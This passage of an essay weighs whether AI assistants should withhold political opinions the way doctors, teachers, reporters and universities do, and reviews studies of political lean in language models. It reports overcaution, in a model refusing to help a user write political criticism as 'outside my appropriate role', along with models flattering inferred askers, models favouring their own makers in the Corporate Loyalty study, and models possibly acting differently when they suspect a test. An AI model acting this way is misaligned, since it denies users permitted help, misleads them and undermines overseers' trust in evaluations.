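Doctors who support abortion can also leave patients without help. In the main survey, strong majorities supported access to abortion, but fewer were willing to take any part in abortion-related care, even as consultants. Some commenters thought abortion had nothing to do with their specialty, some did not know where to refer patients, and some mentioned fear of harassment or violence. A patient who learned her doctor's opinion therefore couldn't infer much about the help the doctor would give.

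Doctors also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to patients. One commenter complained that faculty members who opposed abortion to any degree were "silenced and devalued by the leadership". Many doctors at a hospital could be keeping quiet because they respect patients' choices, or because they are afraid of their colleagues.

These comments are the doctors' own accounts, and nobody checked them against what patients experienced. The doctors who wrote them may also be unusually thoughtful or angry about the subject. The survey took place before the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, a decision that changed what doctors in some states can legally offer.

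Schmidt, Spieker and colleagues (2021), in *Variability in Primary Care Physician Attitudes Toward Medicaid Work Requirement Exemption Requests*, studied a decision in which a doctor's politics could lead to a patient losing their health insurance. Several states wanted people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, to work or do similar activities for 80 to 100 hours a month. People with serious medical problems could get an exemption only if a doctor vouched for them. The researchers asked primary care doctors in four states about a patient with depression who would lose coverage in about three weeks without an exemption. They received 715 responses, a rate of about 21%.

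When the patient had major depression, which the rules were meant to cover, only 46% of doctors said they would help. After adjustment for other factors, Republican doctors had about 75% lower odds of helping than Democrats. Odds are the number of people who would help divided by the number who would not, so the difference in the share who would help is smaller than 75% may suggest. For example, if 60% of Democrats would help, about 28% of comparable Republicans would.

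Doctors who objected to the paperwork were also much less willing to help, so politics was not the only influence. Some doctors would also have departed from the rules in the patient's favor, with 25% willing to help a patient whose minor depression did not qualify. A decision to help or to refuse could reflect a view about welfare policy that the patient never hears.

### Teachers who think they are silent

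Teachers may reveal their politics without realizing it. McAvoy and Diana Hess use the term "political seepage" for views that slip out in passing, as when the economics teacher Ms. Wishner presented a disputed claim about Obama's record as plain fact. McAvoy cites research by Nancy and Richard Niemi, who found that teachers who make such remarks typically don't remember them and believe they don't share their politics in class. Surveys that ask teachers whether they stay neutral may therefore overstate how many do.

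Students are not reliable judges either. Hess and McAvoy's study, which ran from 2005 to 2009 according to Michigan Public (2015), covered 1,001 students and 35 teachers. The researchers commonly found that students in the same class disagreed about whether their teacher was sharing political views, so at least some of those students must have been wrong. McAvoy suggests that Republican students might hear a remark like Ms. Wishner's as bias while many of their classmates accept it as true. If so, the students most likely to adopt the opinion don't notice that it is one.

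When teachers disclose their political views, students at least know what they are hearing. According to the student newspaper article *Freedom of teach*, Hess and McAvoy found that most students did not change their beliefs after hearing their teacher's views. Hess told the newspaper that students also learned from what the teacher said, as long as they did not think the teacher was trying to indoctrinate them.

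This is encouraging but not conclusive. A minority of students may have changed their minds, and over a teacher's whole career that could be a lot of people. If the finding relies on students' own reports, it would also miss the kind of influence that worried Stanley Fish, which students don't notice. And it doesn't show whether seepage influences students more than open disclosure does.

Disclosure also doesn't necessarily make a teacher unpopular. In research by Liebertz and Giersch, summarised by PoliSciData, university students had no meaningful preference between moderately political professors and non-political ones, and some found a professor who expressed political views more appealing. But when a professor's ideology seemed intense, the class became much less attractive to students on the other side. These findings concern which classes students would like to take, and a popular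 professor could still be unfair.

### What silence does for trust

The case for keeping quiet is stronger when the purpose is to protect trust. In *Partisanship and Trust in Personal Doctors*, O'Brian and Kent (2025) asked 1,150 Americans to choose between two imaginary dermatologists. Each dermatologist had a randomly assigned patient rating, distance, type of medical school, race, gender and political party. The effect of being a Democrat on a dermatologist's chance of being chosen differed by 28 percentage points between Democratic and Republican respondents. Among women and several minority groups, sharing a doctor's party mattered at least as much as sharing the doctor's gender or race.

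The same reaction could harm a real patient, although a party label in a table is much blunter than a passing remark, and choosing an imaginary dermatologist has no real consequences. O'Brian and Kent mention the actor Bob Odenkirk, whose heart doctor had put up signs around the office saying that it did not accept Obamacare. Odenkirk dismissed the doctor's advice to take cholesterol-lowering drugs, partly because of the doctor's conservative politics. Defenders of disclosure say that it lets an audience allow for bias, but it may also lead patients to reject good advice that has nothing to do with politics.

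Patients can also attach politics to a doctor who has kept quiet. In another experiment, O'Brian and Kent showed some participants a real headline in which Trump called Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known adviser on COVID-19, a Democrat. Trump voters who saw it reported less trust in their own doctors than Trump voters who did not, while Biden voters who saw it reported more, even though their doctors had done nothing in the meantime. National surveys show a similar split developing over time. In 2013, Republicans trusted their personal doctors slightly more than Democrats did, but by 2022 Democrats were 12 percentage points more likely to trust theirs a great deal. O'Brian and Kent attribute much of this change to the political fight over the pandemic.

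Journalists have a similar problem. O'Brian and Kent cite Kent's earlier finding that Republicans' trust in the press fell as the average journalist became more liberal. Many newsrooms forbid reporters to declare their politics, but readers can still form a view of who works there, and that view seems to affect how much they trust the institution. The finding is a correlation over several decades, when much else changed in politics and the news business. It can't show whether readers would trust a particular story less if its reporter had declared a party. But it suggests that individual members' silence is not enough to make a profession look neutral.

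Schools face the same suspicion. *Americans' Attitudes about Political Neutrality in Public Schools* (Torres, 2026) reports a survey of 537 American adults. Of these, 57% said schools should not promote any particular political views, and almost half did not know whether their local schools were doing so. Among those who thought they knew, 69% believed the schools were promoting either liberal or conservative views.

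Torres also found that people judge disclosure partly by whose side it favours. Participants read about a teacher who told his government class that he had voted for Trump, for Kamala Harris or for an unnamed candidate. Democrats and Republicans were about one and a half times as likely to object when the teacher supported the other party's candidate. This result is somewhat uncertain, because it disappeared when Torres grouped people by their opinion of Trump instead of by party. If it holds, a teacher who shares the politics of the local parents could disclose them with little complaint, while a colleague with the opposite politics would get into trouble for doing the same. A rule of silence would treat the two teachers equally if the school enforced it equally.

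Professionals can therefore have good reason to keep quiet about politics even when doing so doesn't make their work more impartial. But a doctor's silence protects a patient's trust whether or not the doctor deserves it, because the patient has no reason to question advice that doesn't sound political. As Hersh told Neergaard, patients choosing a doctor "don't necessarily know what they're getting ahead of time".

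Making the service fairer takes methods other than keeping quiet. Hersh suggested to the Yale Daily News that liberal doctors who are uncomfortable discussing guns should learn what safe storage involves, so they can help patients who intend to keep their guns. Kim's work points to another method, comparing the care doctors give with clinical guidelines. A hospital that did this could find that some of its doctors were overtreating dying patients, even if none of them had ever talked about politics at work.

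## Does the comparison with professionals hold for an AI assistant?

People who compare AI assistants with good professionals often leave some steps of the argument unstated. Written out in full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Professionals who serve a politically mixed public generally do not offer clients their political opinions.
2. They have good reasons for this. Clients depend on them, may be unable to leave or answer back, and may mistake an opinion for expertise. A declared opinion can also damage trust in a whole institution, and clients are entitled to make up their own minds.
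3. These reasons apply to an AI assistant about as strongly as they do to a professional.
4. No difference between the two gives an assistant a good reason to speak where a professional would keep quiet.
5. Therefore an AI assistant should not, by default, offer users political opinions of its own.

Professionals' custom of withholding political opinions doesn't by itself show that an AI assistant should do the same. Surgeons also scrub their hands before operating, but an AI assistant has no reason to. The custom of withholding opinions matters only because of the reasons behind it, so the argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4.

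Step 1 also limits how much the argument can prove. The AMA tells doctors not to start political conversations but lets them answer a patient who asks. An assistant that followed the same rule would stop volunteering opinions but might still give one on request. Anyone who wants it to decline even then has to compare it to a stricter profession, such as news reporting, and show that the reasons for that strictness also apply to an assistant.

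### Which reasons carry over

Patients may be afraid of displeasing their doctor, but users have no closely comparable fear of displeasing an AI assistant. Someone who objected to ChatGPT's views on immigration would still get help with their spreadsheet. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, cite research suggesting that people tell chatbots private things partly because they are less afraid of judgment.

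People can also depend on an adviser they don't fear. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that reliance builds up as users return to an assistant for months, tell it about themselves and let it adapt to them, while the developer keeps control of how it behaves. Lange thinks even a general-purpose assistant can create such reliance in ordinary use. Dependence is therefore a weak reason to withhold political opinions from someone looking up a recipe, but a much stronger reason to withhold them from someone who has discussed their divorce with the same assistant every night for months.

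The comparison with Weber's lecture hall fits less well, because his students could not leave or reply, while a user can do both immediately unless a school or employer requires them to use a particular assistant. But part of Weber's argument still applies. He wanted professors to argue politics in the press and at meetings, where opponents could answer them. A conversation with an assistant is usually private, so no opponent hears it, and a user who wants the other side has to think to ask for it.

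The worry that people will mistake an opinion for expertise applies more strongly to an assistant. Patients have some reason to discount a cardiologist's view of tariffs because they know the cardiologist hasn't studied them. An assistant may have explained a rash, a tax form and a trade treaty to the same user, who can't easily tell where its competence ends. Bertina and Shakeri cite an analysis of algorithmic advice as a "credence good", a product whose quality users cannot observe directly and so judge by signs such as fluent language and a confident tone. They also describe an experiment in which people compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 personal dilemmas with those of newspaper advice columnists. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, although they preferred to take their own problems to a human.

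But an assistant often does know a lot about tariffs, so it can't claim ignorance as the cardiologist can. Like an economist's, its expertise doesn't settle whether saving some jobs is worth higher prices. This is a good reason for an assistant to mark where the evidence stops and values begin. It is a weaker reason for silence, because the assistant could still give a view on the values and label it as one.

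Institutional trust is the professional reason that best fits an AI assistant. A newspaper worries that one reporter's lawn sign will make readers doubt its other reporters, but it can say that the reporter was speaking personally. OpenAI could hardly say that about ChatGPT, which talks to everyone under the same name. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all seemed to prefer less slanted answers. That finding doesn't cover how people react to an opinion stated openly at the end of a fair answer, but a company with customers in every party has an obvious reason not to risk putting some of them off.

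An assistant has about as much reason as a professional to respect the judgment of the person it advises, and neither has to stay silent to do so. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2025) argues that better facts should persuade people, and that an assistant that could never change a user's mind would have to avoid repeating good arguments. If an assistant states an opinion on rent control, a user might change their mind after weighing the evidence, which uses their own judgment, or because the assistant sounded sure, which mostly relies on the assistant's.

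The professional comparison therefore works better with reporters than with doctors. This supports the view that an assistant should stay quiet even when users ask, since reporters follow the stricter rule. But it also changes the reason for staying quiet, because the AMA wants to protect the patient, whereas a newspaper is largely protecting its own reputation.

### Four differences and the replies to them

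#### No second voice

A doctor who says nothing about abortion law in the clinic can still testify about it to legislators. Codes that restrict what doctors say at work leave them this freedom, which makes the restriction much easier to accept. An AI assistant meets the public only at work, so the same restriction leaves it nowhere else to give the public its opinions.

The Good Project's *What's Good and What's Bad about the Professions as Currently Constituted?* accepts a doctor supporting a candidate, as long as her messages have nothing to do with her medical practice, but argues that a reporter who joins a march weakens her reporting. The difference is whether the professional role might overlap with the cause. By that standard, an AI assistant has almost no room to take a side, because users ask it about nearly every cause people march for.

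One reply is that an assistant loses less than a professional does by staying silent. A doctor banned from ever expressing political opinions would lose some of their freedom as a citizen, while an assistant can't vote or run for office. (Whether it has opinions to suppress is a separate question.) The public might lose a useful judgment, but the assistant can still supply the facts and arguments behind it.

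Some people, like an AI assistant, can't step out of their role to give political opinions. In Britain, according to The Spectator Australia's *For the sake of the constitution, please shut up* (2017), the monarch, the Speaker of the House of Commons and senior judges must avoid expressing political views in public and even in "semi-private". People accept this because of the office. An assistant's inability to step out of its role therefore doesn't defeat the case for reticence, though it does make the family doctor a poor model for it.

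#### No fixed role

A doctor whose patient asks about tariffs can truthfully say that the appointment isn't for that. An AI assistant can't say the same, because explaining tariffs is part of the service its developer sells. Lange lists advice, learning, emotional support, companionship and collaboration among the roles that assistants now fill, and Bertina and Shakeri call them "multi-specialist counselors". The human versions of these roles have different norms. A tutor might withhold an opinion that a friend would readily give, and asking for professional reticence doesn't settle which role the assistant should copy.

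A vague role can also become an excuse for refusal. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested how models handle criticism of governments. One reason a model gave for declining to write such material was that it would involve "sensitive political activities that are outside my appropriate role". The user had asked for help with their own political message, not for the model's opinion.

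The mixture of roles can also support reticence. A user who has spent an hour describing panic attacks is still vulnerable when they ask about the election. If a developer can't reliably tell when the assistant is acting as a confidant and when as a tutor, the developer has some reason to apply the more cautious norm to both roles. This is a fair reason to withhold the assistant's own opinions but not to withhold information, since the same user may need to know what the candidates propose for mental health care.

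#### No licence to lose

A doctor who exploits patients can lose the right to practise, and the patient knows whom to complain about. Bertina and Shakeri argue that responsibility for an assistant's advice is spread so widely among designers, service providers, regulators and users that nobody clearly answers for it. They note that several US states have restricted or banned AI therapy without professional oversight.

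Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, replies that the law could place the duties on AI companies. Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers often have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's interest, and Erickson wants a similar standard for conversational AI. Erickson argues that companies design these products to seem like trusted advisers, and that the companies can carry the duty even if, as critics may object, a tool cannot owe anyone loyalty.

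Lange also wants fiduciary duties for developers but points to a difference that this reply doesn't remove. A developer designs its relationship with users and can later change the terms on its own, which doctors and teachers cannot do. OpenAI, for example, can revise its Model Spec, and according to Lawfare, no independent body settles disputes about what such documents mean.

Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, proposes a partial remedy. Speaking for himself and not for Anthropic in a talk at Yale Law School, Carlsmith (2026) said companies should have to publish these documents and announce changes promptly, so that the public can protest. He accepted that a company could evade the rule or ignore the protests. Regulators may provide another check. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes a policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in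 July 2026, aimed at companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert considers the commission's premise speculative. The proposal is about hidden distortion, so it might not apply to an assistant that openly stated an opinion.

The lack of oversight of AI assistants is a poor reason to let them share more opinions. Reporters in most democracies don't need a licence either, and their employers hold them to the strictest rules of all. If an adviser is harder to punish for abusing its influence, that is a reason to want it to have less. The lack of oversight matters more to whether users can believe a developer's claim that its assistant is impartial.

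#### Few alternatives

A patient who can't stand a doctor's politics can usually find another doctor. Carlsmith counts only three or four leading AI companies and doubts that there will be many more, because the industry needs so much capital. Some alternatives have different political leanings, but Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that the newer models appearing on conservative social media sites perform unevenly. Users also can't always judge a model's politics by its brand. According to Free Systems, Elon Musk's Grok gave the most left-wing answers to contentious questions of any major model released by late summer 2025.

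The shortage of alternatives strengthens the case for reticence, even though switching assistants takes only a minute. The only doctor in a village has more reason to be careful about politics than one of fifty in a city, even if patients can easily travel to see another doctor.

### Universities, civil servants and judges

If an assistant speaks for an institution and has no private life, institutions and public offices may be a better comparison. Some readers already interpret Anthropic's policy this way. In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, Rozenshtein (2026) interprets its request for professional reticence as a form of the philosopher John Rawls's political liberalism, which looks for principles that citizens with very different worldviews can all accept. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so on this reading Anthropic is using a professional norm, such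 as a doctor's reticence, to express an ideal meant for a state.

#### The Kalven Report

The classic argument for a neutral institution is the University of Chicago's *Kalven Report*. In February 1967, the university's president appointed a committee led by the law professor Harry Kalven Jr. to say what part the university should play in political and social action. Two weeks earlier, a meeting with student leaders about a sit-in the previous spring had ended inconclusively, according to The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper.

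Its argument starts from the university's purpose, which is to discover, improve and spread knowledge. Doing this well means questioning every social value and institution, so the committee expected a good university to be upsetting, like Socrates. But it wanted the criticism to come from individual professors and students, with the university serving as "the home and sponsor of critics" and not as a critic itself. To sustain this criticism, a university needs the widest possible range of views among its members. It cannot require them all to favour one policy, so whenever it takes a collective position it censures those who disagree. The committee concluded that a university cannot reach a collective position on public issues without inhibiting the dissent it depends on.

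A university that stays neutral as an institution must therefore give professors and students the fullest freedom to take part in politics as individuals, and it must provide a forum for searching and candid discussion.

The committee allowed two exceptions. First, the university has an obligation to fight back when society threatens its mission or free inquiry. Second, the university cannot avoid acting as an institution when it is an owner, an investor or a giver of honours. In rare cases, these activities may clash so badly with "paramount social values" that it has to weigh the consequences. Otherwise there is a "heavy presumption" against taking positions. Members may challenge this presumption through the university's existing channels. One committee member, the economist George Stigler, objected to the second exception. He thought the university should conduct its business affairs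 honourably but never use them to promote moral or political values.

People have argued about the exceptions ever since. One of Harry Kalven's children, writing in the same student newspaper, describes four decades of debates over student demands that the university take stands, including a campaign for it to divest from companies doing business in Sudan during the genocide in Darfur. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its exception for fundamental human rights. A presumption of neutrality settles ordinary cases, but people still disagree about which cases are extraordinary.

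Some of Kalven's argument applies well to an assistant. A developer has no good mechanism for deciding what its assistant should think about abortion. Carlsmith says that a very small number of people write documents like Claude's constitution, with input from others in the company. An opinion produced this way would not represent the users, and probably not the whole staff either. The duty to provide a forum also applies, and it is a reason for an assistant to discuss political questions rather than refuse them. An assistant that makes the best case for either side on request is doing roughly what the committee wanted a university to do.

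The worry about dissent applies less well to an AI assistant. A junior lecturer may hesitate to criticise a war that the university has endorsed, because the university decides on promotions, but ChatGPT has no such power over its users' careers. An assistant also has no equivalent of a faculty. The University of Chicago can stay silent about a war because hundreds of its members will discuss it and disagree with one another. An assistant's users can supply some of that disagreement, but only if they know enough to ask for it.

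Developers should be most reluctant to borrow the exception for threats to the mission. It allows a university to "defend its interests and its values", and when a university president does so, everyone can see who is speaking and why. An AI company might sincerely regard a strict AI law as a threat to its mission. But if its assistant argued against that law while appearing to give neutral advice, users would have no sign that it was defending the company's interests. The company can instead argue against the law under its own name.

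#### Civil servants and judges

Career civil servants in countries such as Britain have to serve governments of different parties equally well. They can tell a minister privately that a plan will fail, and then carry it out. Their role is closer to OpenAI's rules than medical ethics is, because under those rules the assistant should correct factual mistakes but also write a speech for either party. The comparison is weaker on accountability, since assistants answer to companies rather than elected governments. Obedience to a government isn't always reassuring either. *Loyalty to client, conviction, or constitution?*, a paper on public professionals, considers what they should do when an illiberal state pressures them, given that they serve the public as well as their clients. It would likewise be wrong for a developer to adjust an assistant's answers to please whichever party held power.

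Judges keep quiet about politics off the bench, but in court they rule for one party over another every day. They are allowed to have opinions, but they have to hear both parties, apply the law and explain the result, and the losing party can often appeal. In a paper for a United Nations criminal justice institute, Maitrepierre argues that confidence in the courts used to rest on silence and discretion but now depends on being open about judges' faults and imposing real penalties for misconduct. An AI assistant can copy a judge's discretion easily enough, but providing an equivalent of open hearings and appeals would require institutions that mostly don't exist yet.

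### Conflicts of interest

Professionals who keep their politics private are still expected to disclose conflicts of interest. In Erickson's example, a doctor who recommends a drug trial should tell the patient about any financial stake in the drug's success.

AI developers have a stake in some political questions, including how strictly governments should regulate AI, whether companies may train models on copyrighted books, and who should pay for the electricity that data centres use. A user who asks an assistant about any of these is consulting a product made by an interested party. Jensen's *The Myth of the Neutral Professional* makes a similar point about human experts, whose employers have interests such as profit, power and prestige.

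According to Lange, a conflict of interest is a breach of duty in trust law even if nobody is harmed. A trustee who puts a client's money into a venture from which the trustee profits has done wrong even if the venture succeeds. A fiduciary must eliminate the conflict if possible. Otherwise, they must keep it from affecting their judgment, and if they can't, they must stop the activity. Lange applies these steps mainly to companies that train assistants to keep users engaged, but they also suit political conflicts of interest.

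#### Do models protect their makers?

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models play down scandals about the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from The New York Times and the technology site Hacker News, and gave them to 21 models, three from each company. They used 25 prompts, including requests for a summary and questions about whether the story's author was fair, whether to boycott the company and whether to regulate it more. Other AI models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on tone, substance and completeness.

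A simple comparison of averages would have been misleading, because some models are kinder to everyone and some scandals are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore modelled each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model + story + grader + prompt + θ × (own company) + error

The "own company" term is +½ when the story is about the model's maker and −½ when it isn't, so θ measures how much more favourably models answer about their own company than about others, after adjusting for the other differences. A θ of 1 would mean wholly favourable answers about their own company and wholly unfavourable answers about every other company.

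xAI's models had the largest θ, at 0.15, followed by DeepSeek's at 0.08, Anthropic's at 0.05 and OpenAI's at 0.04. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for any of these four. For Google, Meta and Alibaba, the researchers found no evidence of favouritism. The numbers look small, but a θ near 1 would require absurdly biased answers, so the realistic range is much narrower than the scale suggests.

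One of the stories was about Grok looking up Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. When asked how the user should change their dealings with xAI as a result, and told not to hedge, Grok 4.3 answered that no changes were needed and praised the company's transparency. When asked whether an allegation of improper data use from OpenAI, a rival, was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, DeepSeek's V4 Pro answered no and pointed out that OpenAI was facing copyright lawsuits. Either answer might be defensible on its own. The pattern shows up only across thousands of answers, so an ordinary user would have almost no chance of noticing it.

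Anthropic's models also expressed doubt more often about whether bad news was genuine when it concerned Anthropic. A keyword search suggested that they did so in 22% of answers about Anthropic and 9% of answers about other companies. This resembles how people judged a drug trial more harshly when they knew it concerned ivermectin. Some of the stories were too recent to be in the models' training data, but adjusting for this barely changed the main results.

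The study can't show why the favouritism exists. A company might train it in deliberately or cause it by accident, for instance by training on documents its employees wrote. A model might also develop the tendency itself, because protecting its maker's reputation helps it pursue other goals. Finke and Casper mention a passage of Claude's constitution as a possible cause, and Mowshowitz quotes the same passage in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Under this passage, the harms Claude should weigh include reputational, legal, political and financial harm to Anthropic caused by Claude's own actions. Anthropic may only have wanted to prevent embarrassing behaviour, but a model could easily learn to protect the company's interests more broadly.

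A positive θ also doesn't show whose account of a scandal is right, because rival companies' models might be too harsh. The models may have behaved differently if they suspected a test, which may be one reason the newest model from each of the four companies tended to show the least favouritism. There were few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the researchers had to add some by hand. Still, Google and Meta had plenty of bad press and as much to lose as anyone, so favouritism doesn't seem inevitable when a company builds its own assistant.

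Political reticence would do little about this problem, because a model that declines to say how it would vote can still describe its maker's lawsuit a little too kindly. A few of Claude's answers came closer to what a conscientious professional would do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 sometimes mentioned that Anthropic had made them, and Opus 4.7 told one user to treat its analysis with suitable scepticism. No other model in the study did this. In one case Opus 4.7 declined to say whether the user should boycott Anthropic, because "I have an obvious conflict of interest here". Finke and Casper suggest that developers should deliberately train models to disclose such conflicts. The disclosures were rare, though, and Anthropic's models favoured their maker overall despite them. A developer that followed this advice would still need to test whether its models' answers had become fairer.

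## Does an assistant have political views to withhold, and is it honest to deny them?

A doctor who won't tell patients how she votes still has political opinions, but it isn't obvious that an AI assistant has any to withhold. There are three main accounts of what a model might have instead.

- The model has no opinions. It writes whatever the prompt calls for, so an argument for higher taxes reveals no more about it than an argument against them.
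- The model has stable dispositions. If training has left it favouring the same side however someone puts the question, that tendency does the work of an opinion, whether or not the model experiences anything.
- The model has a lean that varies with the wording. Its answers favour one side overall, but a different phrase, format or user can weaken the preference or reverse it.

Researchers can test these accounts by changing the wording of a question and seeing whether the model changes sides.

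### Why questionnaires are weak evidence

Many researchers have given models political questionnaires designed for people, especially the Political Compass Test. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". As *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) points out, respondents must choose one of four degrees of agreement or disagreement, with no neutral option. A model trained to stay balanced can only pick a side or refuse, so the test cannot record the behaviour its developer wanted.

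The larger models usually score as left-wing and libertarian. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, examined how much the testing method affects this result. They gave the test to eight fairly small open models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of instructions, answer formats and other details. Changing the language alone often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10. They also showed that random answers average out at the centre. The smallest model's answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction exactly half the time, as random answers would, so its politics can't be inferred from its apparently centrist score.

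But the same study contains evidence of a real disposition. Google's largest Gemma model gave left-leaning answers to 71% of the economic questions. When the researchers told it to answer as a centrist, its answers became milder but did not change direction much. The share that used the "strongly" options fell from 61% to 21%, while the share that leaned left fell only to 64%.

Models also adjust their answers to the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put survey questions to six leading models and compared their answers with those of American Democrats and Republicans. The models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the 500 questions that divided the parties most. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to 14–43%, so all six models were closer to Republicans on most of these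 questions. An asker who claimed to be a progressive Democrat moved them much less, to 85–93%, partly because they had less room to move in that direction.

Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that a questionnaire with no stated asker isn't neutral either. They asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When the asker wasn't identified, the models named the answer Democrats prefer 75% of the time, and they usually described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. A questionnaire may therefore partly measure how a model tailors its answers to suit an imagined left-leaning academic. This is plausible but not certain, because a model might attribute its own preferred answer to the asker.

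### How wording changes the answer

In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs among seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% among three closed commercial models. Among the commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs of multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

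The paired terms don't mean exactly the same thing, so some change in a model's answers is reasonable. A low reversal rate also doesn't prove that a model has firm views, since a model that stays neutral both times never changes sides. Still, the differences between models suggest that sensitivity to wording is avoidable. The researchers also compared the open-weight models' multiple-choice answers with their free-form writing on matched questions. The two fell on the same side in only 70.6% of cases, which is another reason not to use questionnaire scores to predict what users will read.

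Free text has its own measurement problems. Many studies fill a template, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?", with a series of topics. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared templated prompts with more natural ones that another model wrote using real user messages as examples. Both sets covered six subjects, including climate change, immigration and the war in Ukraine, and asked for writing help, information or the model's opinion. Three other AI models scored the answers from −2 to +2, with each end representing one side of the dispute and zero meaning neutral.

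On prompts meant to be neutral, GPT 5.4 mini's answers were on average 0.48 points from neutral when the prompts were templated and 0.07 points when they were natural. The gap was largest for requests for help with writing about climate change, where the model leaned towards urgent action by 1.56 points with templated prompts and 0.06 with natural ones. Chalkidis blames the phrases that fill the templates, such as "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which already implies that climate change calls for a response. Some of the bias that earlier studies attributed to models may therefore have come from the researchers' questions.

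Natural prompts also revealed a lean that neutral questions had not. When users asked in neutral terms for GPT 5.4 mini's opinion on immigration, its average answer was almost exactly balanced. When their question implied support for more immigration, the average moved 0.92 points towards that side, but when it implied support for less, the average stayed at zero.

This seems to conflict with Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models shift their answers most for conservatives. But in their study, askers stated their party and then asked a multiple-choice question, while Chalkidis's users revealed their views through the wording of an ordinary request. The two studies also mostly tested different models. Chalkidis's method is closer to ordinary use, so his result is probably the better guide to what happens when someone chats about immigration, though he examined only two models in detail.

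### Nearly 150,000 texts about Sweden

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) reports the study that Chalmers University publicised after Sweden's September 2026 election. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from popular online voting guides, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, opinion pieces and policy briefs. Each combination had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Six models wrote a total of 148,302 texts in Swedish, and another AI model classified each text by the side it took.

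With neutral prompts, the model behind ChatGPT produced mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on only nine and wrote mostly one-sided support on 50. No model wrote mostly against any proposal. That may reflect the prompts more than the models, because the researchers' example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". A model that responds by making the case for the euro is arguably following the instruction.

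Two proposals about gender help distinguish a political disposition from a habit of agreeing. One would introduce a third legal gender, and the other would repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), Grok opposed the first (−0.46) and supported the second (+1.92), which is the conservative position on both. The other five models averaged about +0.8 on each. Few people would support both proposals, so these models seem to have agreed with whatever the prompt proposed.

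All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's main centre-left party, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable. The measure would also place a model that wrote perfectly balanced text closest to whichever party had the mildest positions, because the model would score zero on everything. Human reviewers had not yet finished checking the AI classifications. Chalmers University of Technology adds that the researchers tested isolated requests, without the conversation history a regular user builds up.

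### What readers notice

Another approach is to ask people to rate the slant of models' answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

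Some of those answers were openly opinionated. When the researchers asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that it should be abolished and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Slant also varied widely by company, with raters seeing about four times as much in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they considered roughly neutral.

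These ratings avoid the artificiality of a questionnaire, but they measure how answers look to readers. Hall accepts that an accurate answer may seem slanted and that a neutral-sounding one may be wrong. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier, so the company rankings may well have changed.

### Which account fits best?

Models readily argue for either side, which supports the view that they have no opinions. In the Swedish study, they followed instructions to support a proposal in 83–93% of texts and instructions to oppose one in 97–99%. But a good barrister can also argue either side and still have a view about who is guilty. Grok's consistent conservatism on gender is harder to explain if models have no opinions, as is the Gemma model that kept leaning left after the researchers told it to be centrist.

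Models do seem to have stable dispositions on a few issues. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* that no prompting technique changed the models' positions on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians. Other positions did change, and in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used.

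The third account fits best. Most models have some lean, but its size and sometimes its direction depend on the issue, the wording and the user. People are similar to some extent, since their survey answers also change with the framing of a question. An assistant that declines to give an opinion is therefore usually withholding something, but it may be closer to the answer that one particular wording would have produced than to a settled view.

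### Three ways of declining

People normally see a moral difference between declining to reveal something and saying something false. A doctor who says "I'd rather not discuss politics" has deceived nobody, but a committed party member who says "I have no political views" has lied. This distinction is harder to apply to an assistant, because lying usually requires believing that the statement is false, and nobody knows whether a model has beliefs in that sense. A more practical test is whether the reply would give a reasonable user a false idea of how the assistant behaves.

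OpenAI draws a similar line in its Model Spec. By default, its assistant must not deliberately say anything untrue or leave out information that would materially change the user's understanding. This rules out even white lies, such as promising a user who has cheated that their partner will forgive them. In its rules on protecting confidential information, OpenAI prefers that the assistant refuse to answer rather than lie outright or by omission.

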